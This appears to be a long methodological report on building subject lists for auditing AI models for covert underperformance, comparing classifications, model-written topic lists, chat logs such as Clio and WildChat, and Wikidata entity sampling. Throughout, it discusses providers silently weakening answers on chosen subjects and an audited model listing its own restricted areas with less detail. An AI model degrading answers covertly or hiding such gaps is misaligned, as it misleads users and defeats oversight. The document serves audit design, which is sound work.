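The Library of Congress Classification, which many US research libraries use to arrange their shelves, has 21 broad classes. *SHELF* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well AI systems handle library cataloguing, uses all 21 as subject labels. *SuperGPQA* (2025), a benchmark of 26,529 graduate-level questions, has its own subject tree. The table compares both classifications with the occupational database and Wikipedia's categories.

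| Scheme | Made for | Size and depth | Last revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library of Congress Classification | Arranging books on shelves | 21 broad classes, with several levels of subdivisions | Continuous |
| O*NET | Describing jobs in the US | 1,016 occupational titles, with 18,838 tasks below them | Occupations 2019, tasks August 2026 |
| *SuperGPQA* | Testing language models on graduate subjects | 13 disciplines, 72 fields, 285 subfields | Published February 2025 |
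| Wikipedia's categories | Helping readers browse an encyclopedia | No fixed number of levels | Continuous |

A library scheme covers a wide range of subjects, including religion, warfare and cookery, but only those that people write books about. It leaves out anything too specific for a book, such as a bug in one user's spreadsheet. New subjects are also added late, because cataloguers don't need a place for a subject until someone has written a book on it. An auditor who chose this scheme would have few earlier evaluations to copy from. *SHELF* reports that MTEB, the best-known collection of tests for systems that turn text into numerical representations, has 1,451 task definitions, none of which concerns library cataloguing.

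The occupational list has nearly the opposite gap. It is full of practical work but lacks the personal questions people ask AI models, such as those about their own symptoms, their marriages and how to vote. Some of these subjects appear only from the professional's side, such as diagnosis among a doctor's tasks. A provider that weakened medical answers only for worried patients could still pass an audit whose questions all sounded like a doctor's. The list also includes military titles but has no tasks for them from which to write questions.

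Science, engineering and medicine supply 77.2% of the questions in *SuperGPQA*, so an audit that drew questions from it at random would mostly cover those disciplines. Giving each of the 285 subfields an equal chance of being drawn would remove the effect of the uneven question counts, but the audit would still cover only subjects that universities teach. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) sorts the questions of existing benchmarks by subject and has only one entry for the general knowledge people use in everyday life, alongside others as broad as law and history.

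Wikipedia's volunteers revise its categories constantly and can put an article in any number of them. This helps with new subjects and with subjects that cross branches, but it creates many duplicates. Two categories at the same depth can also differ hugely in breadth. Wikipedia excludes most how-to material, which is much of what people want from an AI model.

### New subjects and old entries

A recent release can contain old entries. O*NET's *What's New?* (2026) dates release 31.0 to August 2026, but the compilers updated task ratings for only 205 occupations in that release, about a fifth of the titles. The list of occupations is the 2019 version, which entered the database in November 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared. Each row of the task file is dated, so an auditor can see which fields have not been updated recently and search those for missing subjects.

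New work can enter the database between revisions of the occupations through a separate file of 338 "emerging tasks", which are new or revised statements proposed for future data collection. O*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0* records emerging tasks about drones that artificial intelligence and subject experts identified for 55 occupations. An auditor who leaves out the emerging tasks may miss drones altogether, but including them could give drones too much weight. Each task belongs to exactly one occupation, so drones would appear in at least 55 entries. If every entry had an equal chance of being drawn, drones would be at least 55 times as likely to be drawn as a subject that appears in one entry.

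The same thing happens on a smaller scale whenever two occupations share a subject. Analysts word the task differently for each occupation, so the auditor gets two entries for one subject. The database also contains 2,087 "detailed work activities", general descriptions that tasks from different occupations can share. Using these as entries removes many duplicates, but makes the list about one-ninth as long and its entries broader.

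### Where the design of machine learning chips would fall

Anthropic named machine learning chip design as one of the subjects of the original Fable 5 safeguard. An auditor who didn't know this would have had to find that subject through a more general list.

In O*NET, chip design would most naturally fall under computer hardware engineers, who have 18 tasks. Only one of those tasks covers designing chips, and it also covers printers and disk drives. If the auditor draws 300 of the 18,838 tasks with equal chances, the chip task has a 1.6% chance of being drawn, the same as a separate task about recommending equipment to control dust and humidity. Even if the chip task is drawn, the auditor could fairly write a question about disk drives and leave chip design untested. The closest work activity, designing "electronic or computer equipment or instrumentation", is broader still.

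Machine learning chips fall under two of the 21 broad classes in the Library of Congress scheme. Computer science is part of mathematics, in class Q (science), while computer hardware is part of electrical engineering, in class T (technology). A cataloguer with a book on these chips would choose one class, probably T. Auditors don't have to place the subject in one class, so they can miss it. Someone writing questions for class T also has to cover bridges, mines and photography, and may assume that anything about machine learning belongs to Q. The person writing for Q may assume that chips belong to T. If both make these assumptions, neither will write a question about machine learning chips.

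Boundary notes can prevent this. For each entry, the auditor writes down what it includes, which closely related subjects it excludes, and which entries cover those instead. Writing notes for thousands of entries is tedious, so an auditor might do it only where branches of the classification meet. The notes ensure that someone is responsible for each subject, though they don't make the entries more specific.

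### Lists written by a language model

A language model can write a list of topics in seconds, at whatever level of detail the auditor asks for. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026) used one to look for "proprietary alignment", their term for mechanisms a provider uses to shape a model's behaviour to its own objectives. This overlaps with covert underperformance, since evasive or misleading answers on chosen topics are examples of both.

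The auditors chose a domain, such as subjects that are sensitive in China. They told OpenAI's GPT-4o which model they were auditing and gave it a description of the domain that listed relevant subtopics, historical events and controversies. They asked for a fixed number of topics, each three to ten words long, which had to be specific, varied, potentially controversial and likely to draw different responses from different models. For each topic, GPT-4o wrote questions of 10 to 30 words that varied in framing and became progressively more challenging or sensitive.

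This gave them 100 questions about China, 100 about sensitive political issues in the United States and 50 about the company Meta. They put the questions to eight deployed systems and compared the suspect's answers with those of the other seven. One comparison measured the distance between numerical representations of the answers, and the other used language models to score each answer for evasiveness and slanted framing. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, on its maker's own service, stood out sharply on China but not on the United States. The version hosted by Amazon did not stand out on either. Meta's chatbot stood out on questions about Meta, while the openly released version of the same model did not.

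GPT-4o's topics were therefore good enough to confirm suspicions that journalists had already raised. But because GPT-4o picked them to expose a difference, they are unsuitable as a list for random sampling. If 60 of the 100 answers about China are evasive, the share across everything people ask about China could be far lower. The description also pointed GPT-4o towards known controversies. Arbabi and Kerschbaum say they designed the method to confirm suspected alignment within a chosen domain, and they consider it infeasible to list every topic because the possible topics have no limit. The method would have worked for an auditor of Fable 5 only after someone had thought of AI development as a domain.

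An auditor could adapt the prompts for a random draw by asking for every part of a field instead of its controversies. The question-writing prompt would also need to change, because it tells GPT-4o to ask for information and opinions and to avoid testing reasoning. Those instructions suit a search for censorship, but if a provider made a model slightly worse at engineering, the difference would probably show on harder problems. The statistics also need care, because Arbabi and Kerschbaum treat their questions as independent although they come in groups of ten. With the invented similarity of 0.2 used earlier for topics from one branch, 100 such questions give about as much information as 36 independent ones. This would hardly affect the large difference they found on China, but it could matter for a weaker effect.

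They found that DeepSeek-R1 did not stand out on the Meta questions as a whole, but its answers deviated more on the group about censorship by Meta, which had nothing directly to do with China. Perhaps the theme of censorship triggered the deviation. If so, the trigger cut across the branches of the list, which could happen with any list of subjects, and an auditor who looked only at the average for each domain would have missed it.

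### Different models write different lists

The auditor's choice of model also affects what the list contains. In *Who Writes the Codebook?*, Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026) had eight models from five companies build codebooks, the category systems researchers use to sort interview material. The material was 668 interviews from one organisation, in six themes such as AI training and employee engagement. For each theme, every model received the same 15 interviews and the same instructions, for a total of 48 codebooks.

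The codebooks differed considerably. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote an average of 15.0 lower-level categories, and DeepSeek v4-pro wrote 25.0. More categories did not reliably cover more of the material. When the models applied their own codebooks to all the interviews, DeepSeek assigned categories to 66.3% of the passages, Claude Sonnet 5 to 74.5% with 22.0 categories, and GPT-4.1 to 60.6%, the lowest figure. On workload, Claude Opus 4.8 had separate categories for working hours and stress, which GPT-4.1 lacked, while GPT-4.1 had a category for fragmented work and task switching, which Opus did not separate out.

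These coverage figures do not measure undercoverage, because a passage could go without a category if it was irrelevant or if the model returned no answer for it. The figures also include a residual category that Tamme and colleagues added to every codebook for relevant material that fitted nowhere else. The models were not allowed to create residual categories of their own, so several vague categories could not mask a poor set. An auditor should adopt the same rule, because an entry such as "miscellaneous computing topics" is too vague to write questions from.

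Repeated runs of the same model agreed more closely than different models did. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, three runs of one model with its own codebook agreed at between 0.76 and 0.92 on average. Different models applying one shared codebook agreed at about 0.69. If a model sorts topics nearly the same way twice, an auditor can conclude that the model is consistent, but a second model may still sort them differently.

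Tamme and colleagues had each model write only one codebook per theme, so some of the variation may be due to chance. They also had no human codebook for comparison and do not claim to know which model did best. Their instructions capped the number of categories, asked for as few as possible and banned any that the sample did not support, whereas an auditor wants as many subjects as possible, including ones not yet found in any sample. The same eight models might differ more or less if given instructions suited to an auditor.

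### When the list has the same gaps as the audited model

The worst arrangement is to have the audited model write the list. If a provider has weakened the model's answers about pretraining pipelines, the model could also give a weakened answer when asked to list the subjects within AI development. The list would then have the least detail in the area the auditor needs to test, but would still look ordinary. A closely related model may have the same restriction. Arbabi and Kerschbaum avoided this problem because OpenAI made none of the eight systems they compared. They also excluded the judges from the comparison so that no judge would score its own answers.

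Using another company's model doesn't remove gaps that come from shared training material. Several models may all omit a subject if little public text exists about it or if it is newer than their training data. Arbabi and Kerschbaum similarly note that the systems used for comparison can agree closely and still share a bias from their region or training data. The paper's statistical check cannot reveal such a bias, and comparing the models' topic lists cannot reveal a subject that all of them omit.

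It is unclear how much variety another company's model adds. In the codebook study, the four Anthropic models agreed with one another at about 0.71, and four models from four other companies agreed at about 0.68. The difference is small, and the comparison is imperfect because an Anthropic model wrote the shared codebook. The study also concerns how models sort material into existing categories. Tamme and colleagues did not measure how often two models omit the same subject, which would be more useful to an auditor.

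Much larger lists from several model families could help to answer this. In *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had models from three families write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory. They wanted to get past benchmarks, which test only what "the experimenter thought to ask". An auditor could compare the subjects each family wrote about and add those that only one of them produced. Many of these entries could be useless, however, because the models may have invented their subjects. In a random sample of factual claims from the articles, Wikipedia and selected web sources supported 68.4% and were not enough to settle 30.5%. An unsettled claim may well be about a real subject, but some will be about invented ones.

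A published classification and language models can each fill some of the gaps in the other. People set the broad subjects from the classification, so no model can leave out electrical engineering. Models from several companies then list the narrower subjects, including those too new for the classification's last revision. The auditor merges the duplicates and keeps subjects that only one model named, after checking that they exist. The audited model can also write a list, but the auditor uses it only for comparison. If every other model names pretraining pipelines and the audited one does not, the auditor should investigate by testing that subject directly, outside the random draw.

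## Lists built from records of what users ask

A log, the stored record of users' conversations with a model, lets an auditor list subjects that users have asked about, rather than rely on a classification or a language model to suggest what they might ask. Logs include subjects that library and occupational schemes leave out, such as spreadsheet bugs and personal worries. They also show how often each subject comes up, so the auditor can weight subjects by frequency instead of guessing.

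### From a log to a frame

A large log is too long to read, so Anthropic built a system called Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, to sort conversations with Claude. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system's steps in enough detail for an auditor to copy them.

The process starts with a random sample of conversations. A small model summarises what the user wanted in each one and leaves out personal details. A second model converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into k clusters, a number the analyst chooses. The algorithm starts with k centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. A larger model reads some summaries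 from each cluster and writes a title and description, and the clusters are then grouped into broader ones. The auditor can use each cluster as an entry in the list of subjects and its share of the conversations as its weight.

Tamkin and colleagues give an example close to the subject of the original Fable 5 safeguard. A user asked how to reduce the load on a graphics chip while fine-tuning a language model. Clio put the conversation in a cluster called "Provide technical guidance on large language model development and implementation". One level up, the entry covers machine learning in general. The top-level entry is "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields", which is too broad to be useful. The lowest-level entry is much closer to "frontier LLM development" than anything in O*NET, although it groups hobbyists with frontier laboratories.

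The method is cheap and fairly accurate at sorting conversations by topic. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49, assuming 1,000 clusters at the lowest level. Clio assigned 94% of 19,476 invented conversations to the right broad category. When reviewers checked clusters of real conversations, about 3% of the conversations in each did not clearly belong there.

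Conversations on several topics are harder to classify because each one goes into a single cluster. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) puts them at roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations in May 2026. A conversation in which someone asks for a recipe and then for help with a pretraining pipeline may be counted only under cooking. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) reduces this problem by first splitting long histories wherever consecutive prompts have few words in common. An auditor whose target population is requests should split conversations in a similar way.

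Cluster sizes are only rough weights. If a sample contains 25 conversations on a subject, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number runs from about 16 to 37. Anthropic says that two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and recommends counting with fixed categories instead. An auditor can use clusters to find subjects, write a definition of each, and have a model count the conversations that fit.

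The labels also need checking. Anthropic warns that Clio's labels tend to overstate problems, so that ordinary legal guidance may become "uncredentialed legal advice". An auditor who wrote questions from that label would test something few users had asked for. Quoting users in the labels would be more faithful but could expose their personal information. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted fake email addresses and other identifying strings in 3,000 synthetic conversations. Labels that quoted examples revealed at least one planted string in 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any.

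### The logs that exist

WildChat is probably the most useful public log. *WildChat* (2024) explains that its compilers gave people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to collect their conversations. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) gives the exact size and dates of the first version. The users were not typical, because the service required no account, which *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) says may have attracted people from countries that ban ChatGPT or people who wanted explicit material. Heavy users also dominate the log more than they do a random sample from Microsoft's Bing Copilot.

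A later version, WildChat-4.8M, is larger but messier. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) removed 677,000 conversations from 3,099 IP addresses that looked shared or were unusually busy. It also excluded everything from September 2024 onwards, because daily traffic had huge spikes that were mostly not real conversation. An auditor who took weights from the raw file could end up drawing many topics from the activity of a few automated accounts.

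LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection, has more conversations in which people test what models can do. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a newer collection of conversations that users of five chatbots shared through public links. People presumably share chats they find funny or impressive, and seldom share chats about private matters such as debt. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* avoids this kind of selection by using the full histories of volunteers whom a research company recruited and paid.

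Providers have larger and more recent logs, but outsiders usually see only summary figures. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes an analysis of 1.5 million consumer conversations, while the HBS AI Institute at Harvard puts the sample at about 1.1 million. The edition of Anthropic's Economic Index released in March (Anthropic, 2026) used one week of data, and the *Economic Index June 2026 report* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced continuous sampling.

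| Source | Size | Period | Whose conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WildChat*, first version | 1,039,785 conversations | April 2023 to May 2024 | People offered free access to ChatGPT |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | About 1 million conversations | Published 2023 | Includes many people testing models |
| Yan and colleagues | 142,808 conversations | April 2023 to October 2025 | People who shared links to their chats |
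| *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* | Over 1.1 million prompts | July to October 2025 | 2,626 paid volunteers in the US |
| OpenAI | 1.1 or 1.5 million conversations | Published 2025 | ChatGPT consumers |
| Anthropic, June Economic Index | Continuous sample | Includes April and May 2026 | Users of Claude's apps, coding tool and API |

The public logs are best used as a source of subjects rather than weights for a traffic-weighted audit in 2026, because their weights describe other users and mostly older models. For example, Anthropic reports that Claude sessions increasingly consist of long tasks the model carries out on its own, which a WildChat user in 2023 could hardly have requested.

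Even a provider's own weights depend on the dates sampled. Tax questions were eight times as common on Claude on 14 April, just before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. An auditor who took weights from a single week in February would give tax too little weight for an audit in April. Use also varies within the week, with personal use rising from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. It would be better to sample days from the whole year, and the auditor should report the dates whichever period is used.

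### Rare subjects and minimum cluster sizes

If the subject of the original Fable 5 safeguard made up 0.03% of conversations, a random sample of 50,000 would contain about 15 conversations on it. To protect privacy, Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts. If the minimum were 25 conversations, the subject would have about a 1% chance of getting its own entry in the list.

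A sample of about 112,500 conversations would have a 95% chance of including at least 25 on the subject, but k-means would also have to put them in the same cluster. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that k-means can group rare topics poorly. A study of 250,000 conversations would include about 75 on the subject. If the minimum cluster size were 50, a single cluster of 75 would be kept, but two clusters of 37 and 38 would not. Anthropic also merges some clusters that are too small to publish, so a subject may be included only as an unnamed part of a broader entry.

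A share of 0.03% is not unusually small. In the January 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic counted over 3,000 different work tasks on Claude.ai, and the ten most common accounted for 24% of conversations. The others therefore averaged at most about 0.025% each, or fewer than 13 conversations in a sample of 50,000. A minimum of 25 conversations could remove most of the work tasks people bring to the model, even though the remaining entries would still cover a large share of its traffic.

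In Mehta's test on the synthetic conversations, requiring at least 25 conversations per cluster reduced the number of published clusters from 54 to 32, a loss of 41%. The remaining clusters still contained 93% of the planted strings. Since Mehta planted these at random, the minimum probably removed only about 7% of the conversations. These figures roughly illustrate how a list can miss many subjects but few requests, though 41% overstates the loss of subjects. The conversations covered only 24 topics, so many of the lost clusters must have been fragments of topics that other published clusters still covered.

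Filtering conversations before clustering them can recover rare subjects. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude pick out conversations about politics and voting, then ran Clio on those alone. If conversations about machine learning made up 1% of traffic and included all of the restricted ones, filtering for them would raise the restricted share from 0.03% to 3%. A sample of 50,000 machine learning conversations would then contain about 1,500 on the restricted subject. Drawing that sample requires a log of at least five million conversations, and someone has to name the field first. An auditor could instead take the fields from a classification and run the filter on each, which would be expensive but would not require anyone to suspect a particular field beforehand.

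### Subjects that only a few users ask about

The Fable 5 restriction mainly affected fewer than 0.1% of organisations, so a random sample of 1,000 would have at least a 37% chance of including none of them. A sample would need at least 2,995 organisations to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

Collecting more conversations from the same organisations doesn't help. If a laboratory outside the sample asks most of the world's questions about pretraining pipelines, the log can grow tenfold without including any of them. Sampling conversations directly from all traffic avoids this problem, but the minimum number of accounts can still remove the subject. For example, if 20 organisations with one account each sent 10,000 requests about chip design between them, a minimum of 25 accounts would remove all 10,000. Tamkin and colleagues intended this kind of protection, and they define private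 information to include anything that could identify a small organisation, such as a business of 15 people.

Concentration also makes a log less informative than its size suggests. The volunteers in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* wrote about 420 prompts each on average, and one person's prompts tend to resemble one another. If the similarity ρ in the design effect were just 0.05, the 1.1 million prompts would be worth about 50,000 independent ones. (The 0.05 is invented, and the calculation assumes that everyone wrote the same number of prompts. If some people wrote far more than others, the loss would be greater.)

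The volunteers are still useful for common personal subjects, which affect many people. They are a poor source for frontier AI development, because public recruitment is unlikely to bring in many people who design training chips, and any chip designers who do volunteer may use a separate account at work.

### Users who stop asking

If a provider weakens its answers on a subject, users may take their questions elsewhere. The subject's share of the log then falls, and so does its weight in an audit based on that log. Suppose a subject accounts for 0.03% of requests, and users stop sending 60% of those requests after the answers get worse. Its share falls to about 0.012%. An auditor who draws subjects in proportion to traffic would then need about 25,000 draws, up from 9,985, for a 95% chance of drawing that subject at least once.

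The 60% is an assumption, and users might react in the opposite way. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) summarises a study of Claude conversations in which a Stanford group found that friction was common and that people often responded by clarifying their request and trying again. An Oxford group found that users tended to push back when Claude refused or disagreed. Bad answers might therefore increase the number of messages on a subject in the short term. Neither finding shows whether those users came back the following month, and users who don't notice that the answers are worse have no particular reason to leave.

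Cleaning the data can remove a degraded subject too. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* left out conversations that consisted only of an immediate refusal, and those tagged as adversarial, explicit or impossible to classify. This was reasonable for a study of conversations with substance, and most of those refusals came from invalid input, but an auditor who copied the filter would lose any subject that the model always refuses to discuss.

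To account for users who left because of the model under test, an auditor can take subjects from a log that predates it, such as WildChat for a model released in 2026. Old logs lack new subjects, so the auditor also needs a recent log, preferably from another provider. If requests about a subject have fallen at one provider but held steady at the others, that subject is worth testing directly, though the decline may have an innocent cause, such as a rival releasing a better coding tool.

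### What the provider controls

The provider under audit usually owns the most relevant log, so it decides which customers to include, how to divide the conversations and what to publish. A provider that wanted to hide a problem could use any of these decisions to keep a subject off the list without falsifying any counts.

Excluding business customers matters most in a case like Fable 5. In August 2026 Anthropic reported on a pilot in which it let three outside groups study Claude's logs. The samples came from individual plans and excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers. If the affected organisations in Anthropic's 0.1% figure were mainly business customers, the pilot left out most of the traffic needed to audit the restriction. The June Economic Index does include API traffic that goes directly through Anthropic, but Anthropic, rather than an auditor, chooses which questions a published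 edition addresses.

Broad categories can hide a subject as effectively as deleting it. For example, a provider could count conversations about pretraining pipelines under a single entry for programming. The provider may also use its own model to summarise the conversations and write the labels, as Anthropic does with Claude in Clio. This carries the same risk as letting the audited model write the list.

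Anthropic disclosed that it redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.33% of the clusters in each of the pilot's studies, which contained between 2.96% and 4.28% of conversations. It says it did this only where clusters described how people had got around its safeguards, and that it gave the researchers its reasons. An auditor can use such figures to account for the withheld conversations in the bound. If the removed clusters were the frame's only gap and contained 4.28% of conversations, 300 draws weighted by traffic that found no degradation, with perfect detection, would limit the degraded share of conversations to about 5.2%, instead of 1%. Omitting clusters below the minimum size would raise the bound further.

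Outsiders can't easily check whether a published list is complete. An auditor could plant conversations on a chosen subject and see whether it appears, but the random sample would have to include enough of them to reach the minimum size. Anthropic considers planting too difficult to seriously threaten its users' privacy. If so, planting is also impractical as a test for auditors.

### What outsiders can get access to

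The pilot is the best precedent for access by agreement. Anthropic believes it was the first time outside researchers had run public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data. The Stanford and Oxford groups each studied about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, studied about the same number from the coding tool Claude Code. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the groups received categories and counts without seeing any conversations. Anthropic has since published the data the groups received.

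The contracts let the researchers publish findings that were inconvenient for Anthropic. They also let Anthropic review the work for accuracy, user privacy, information that could help people break its rules, and its own confidential information. The review for confidential information could be a problem in an audit for covert underperformance, because a provider could plausibly classify a hidden safeguard as confidential. An auditor would want a contract that rules this out.

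Speed is another limitation. Anthropic calls the process slow and resource intensive. The partnerships began in February 2026, and when Anthropic published the results in August, two of the three groups were still working on their reports. By comparison, the silent version of the Fable 5 safeguard lasted less than 48 hours.

Privacy rules prevent auditors from seeing some of the detail they most need. Anthropic assesses its releases against draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board. Under these guidelines, the data must not single out one person, link to records about that person held elsewhere, or support specific conclusions about them. Anthropic also counts it as a harm if a release links an identifiable organisation to undisclosed information. A detailed cluster on pretraining pipelines could cause this harm because only a few laboratories would be behind it.

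These protections will probably make published lists coarser. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users in the pilot's data and failed, though they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic now plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) argue in *CLIOPATRA* that the privacy test is not enough to show that user data is safe, and that systems like Clio need formal privacy guarantees.

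Privacy need not stop a trusted auditor from seeing more than the public does. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it turns off the minimum cluster sizes, and authorised staff can trace results back to individual accounts. The search also covers some API traffic. A provider could run the same kind of search on its own servers, under an auditor's supervision, and let the auditor take away only a list of subjects. The auditor would still have to trust that the provider had supplied the whole log, but the list could include subjects with fewer than 25 conversations.

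An auditor without the provider's cooperation can ask users for their chat histories, as *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* did. The provider then can't choose the categories or remove clusters. To cover specialist subjects, the auditor would have to deliberately recruit people in specialist jobs, then give their conversations less weight so that the frame still reflects ordinary traffic. Many of these people would also need their employer's permission to share conversations from work.

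## Lists built from names of people, places and organisations

Lists of names are easier to get than users' conversations because most are public. A named entity is anything with a proper name, such as a politician, a river or a company. Wikidata, a free database that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia, records millions of named entities by type. Official registers, such as a parliament's list of its members, cover narrower groups but are often more complete.

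An auditor can count the names on such a list and so can easily give each a known chance of selection. The auditor can also put every name into the same question template. If a model then writes well about one river and badly about another that is equally well known, the auditor can rule out the wording as the cause. Occupational tasks and clusters from a log each need their own question, so a poor answer may only mean that the question was hard.

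### From a database to a random draw

Researchers who measure factual accuracy already sample names in this way. FActScore, a 2023 benchmark, has models write about 183 people, chosen partly by popularity, and checks each claim in the answers. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to rivers, natural disasters and car models, with 1,000 of each. Auditors could use its published code for other types of entity.

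The auditors began with a database query that returns every member of a class, such as rivers. They kept the members that have an English Wikipedia page and looked up how many views each page received in 2024. They then divided each class into three tiers, called head, torso and tail, so that each tier accounts for a third of the views. The tiers differ greatly in size. The head of the river class contains 81 rivers, including the Yangtze and the Jordan, out of 40,914 with a page. They drew entities from each tier, aiming for 100 from the head, 200 from the torso and 700 from the tail, spread across continents where possible.

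A sample drawn without tiers will include few or no famous names. If an auditor drew 300 of the 40,914 rivers with equal chances, there would be a 55% chance of missing all 81 rivers in the head, the most popular tier. Tiers also allow a separate bound for each level of popularity. Braslavski and colleagues took all 81 head rivers, 200 from the torso and 719 from the tail, so an audit of their sample would cover the head completely. If the audit found no degradation in the torso and tail samples, the auditor could conclude that at most about 1.5% of the torso and 0.4% of the tail is degraded, assuming perfect detection and equal chances of selection within each tier. The auditor would have to weight the tiers by their real sizes to combine them into one figure, because a tail river had a far smaller chance of selection than a head river.

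Researchers define popularity groups in different ways. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) divides entities at 1,000 and 100,000 monthly page views on Chinese Wikipedia and draws 90 entities evenly from the three resulting groups. *ShadowBench* (2026) combines page views, references and page length into one score and keeps only the top and bottom 10%. That suits an experiment on whether popularity matters, but an auditor who copied it would exclude the middle 80%.

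Encyclopedia page views are an imperfect measure of what people ask an AI model, since they count what people read. View counts can also differ between language editions. Braslavski and colleagues found that views of the English and Chinese pages had a correlation of only 0.16 for natural disasters, compared with 0.62 for rivers. An auditor who has a log of requests to the model could instead count how many mention each name.

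### Names without a Wikipedia page

Requiring a Wikipedia page removes many entities, and Braslavski and colleagues also left out "stubs", pages that Wikipedia's editors have marked as too short.

| | Rivers | Natural disasters | Car models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries in Wikidata | 426,449 | 6,948 | 12,917 |
| With an English Wikipedia page | 40,914 | 3,706 | 7,347 |
| With a page that is not a stub | 17,783 | 3,413 | 6,445 |

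The last row contains about half of the disasters and car models but only 4% of the rivers. Braslavski and colleagues suspect that most of the river entries came in bulk from another database, and many are probably streams that no user has ever asked about. The 4% figure therefore doesn't mean that the list of rivers has 96% undercoverage. To estimate undercoverage, an auditor needs to know which names users mention.

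*WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) took names from the WildChat log. One language model picked out proper nouns from the English messages, and a second model checked them. The researchers then searched Google for each name and collected up to ten web pages. Of the 7,917 entities in the final set, 52% had no Wikipedia page.

Of these entities, 52% had no Wikipedia page among the search results that Zhao and colleagues collected. Some may have had a page that the search did not return, which would make the figure too high. But Zhao and colleagues also dropped every name for which they found no usable web page, and those names presumably had no Wikipedia page either, which would make the figure too low. The figure also counts each name once, however often users ask about it. If users ask more often about famous names, a list taken from Wikipedia would miss less than 52%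 of requests about named entities.

The closest newer figure comes from Saeed and Razniewski, who had language models write encyclopedia articles from memory. GPT-5-mini started from one subject, the engineer Vannevar Bush, and followed its own links to others. Wikipedia covered 56.7% of a random sample of the subjects the model mentioned, leaving about 43% uncovered. It covered all the sampled subjects one link from Bush, but only 51% of those six links away. The 43% figure is close to the earlier result, but it describes what a model mentions rather than what users ask.

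In the same project, all three models started from Bush, but only 7.3% of subjects appeared in all three encyclopedias. This suggests that a second model can add many subjects to a list, though part of the difference between the encyclopedias may come from where each run stopped, since GPT-5-mini wrote about eight times as many articles as either of the others.

Recent benchmarks still rely on Wikipedia. One part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) starts from questions that reflect users' interests, but keeps only those whose answers Wikipedia supports. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) starts from 10,000 Wikipedia page summaries. Both benchmarks test whether models can recall material they probably saw in training, so Wikipedia is a sensible source.

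An auditor has a weaker reason to copy this rule. It raises detection power, because a good reference page makes a bad answer easier to recognise, but it also raises undercoverage. Suppose half of the named entities in the target population have no page. If the auditor leaves them out and detection power on the rest is 0.8, up to 50.6% of the population could still be degraded after 300 clean draws. If the auditor keeps them and detection power falls to 0.3 for every entry, the limit is 3.3%. The auditor should keep the obscure names, provided there is some way to judge the answers, such as other web pages or a rival model. For some names there may be none, as Saeed and Razniewski found no usable web evidence for 28.2% of the subjects that Wikipedia lacked.

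Models are also less accurate on obscure names even when nobody has interfered with them. Zhao and colleagues tested eight models on names with and without a Wikipedia page, and all eight were less accurate on those without one. An auditor who compared a model's answers about an obscure chemist with its answers about Marie Curie could mistake this gap for covert underperformance. It is safer to compare names from the same popularity group, or to check how other companies' models do on the same name.

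The auditor also has to decide how to score "I don't know" replies. Claude 3 Haiku gave no information on more than a quarter of the names in the 2024 test but still came first on the main accuracy score, which ignored such replies. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 led on a second score that counted them as failures. A provider could easily disguise a restriction as ignorance, so an audit should record these replies and check whether the model gives information on other names of similar popularity.

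### Shared names and other languages

English Wikipedia had articles on eight different Colorado Rivers in September 2025. If an auditor draws the one in Argentina and asks about "the Colorado River", the model will probably describe the one in the Grand Canyon. The auditor will then record a good answer for the Argentine river, even though the question didn't specify it.

Zhao and colleagues avoided ambiguity by removing names with more than one meaning. That works for a benchmark, but it creates gaps in a frame. Braslavski and colleagues found that shared names become more common as popularity falls, so removing them mostly removes obscure subjects. It is better to keep the name and add a detail to the question, such as the country. The auditor also has to avoid merging different entities when compiling the list. Saeed and Razniewski warn that their process may combine different places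 called Dresden.

Wikidata sometimes divides similar things unevenly. It lists each version of the BMW 3 Series separately but puts all six generations of the Honda CR-V in one entry, so giving every entry an equal chance of selection would make the BMW more likely to be drawn.

Of the 1,000 car models that Braslavski and colleagues drew from English Wikipedia, only 395 had a Chinese page, so an auditor who built the list from Chinese Wikipedia would start with a rather different set of cars. Wikidata gives each entity a single identifier for all languages, so auditors can easily merge lists from several editions without creating duplicates. But a provider could weaken answers in only one language. If the target population includes requests in Thai, for example, each entry should pair a name with a language, which makes the list longer.

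### Subjects that have no name

Many subjects, including methods and types of task, have no proper name. Two examples are pretraining pipelines and the design of machine learning chips, both covered by the original Fable 5 restriction. An auditor could ask the model to describe every chip maker in Wikidata and get excellent answers, because Anthropic had restricted help with building things, not facts about companies.

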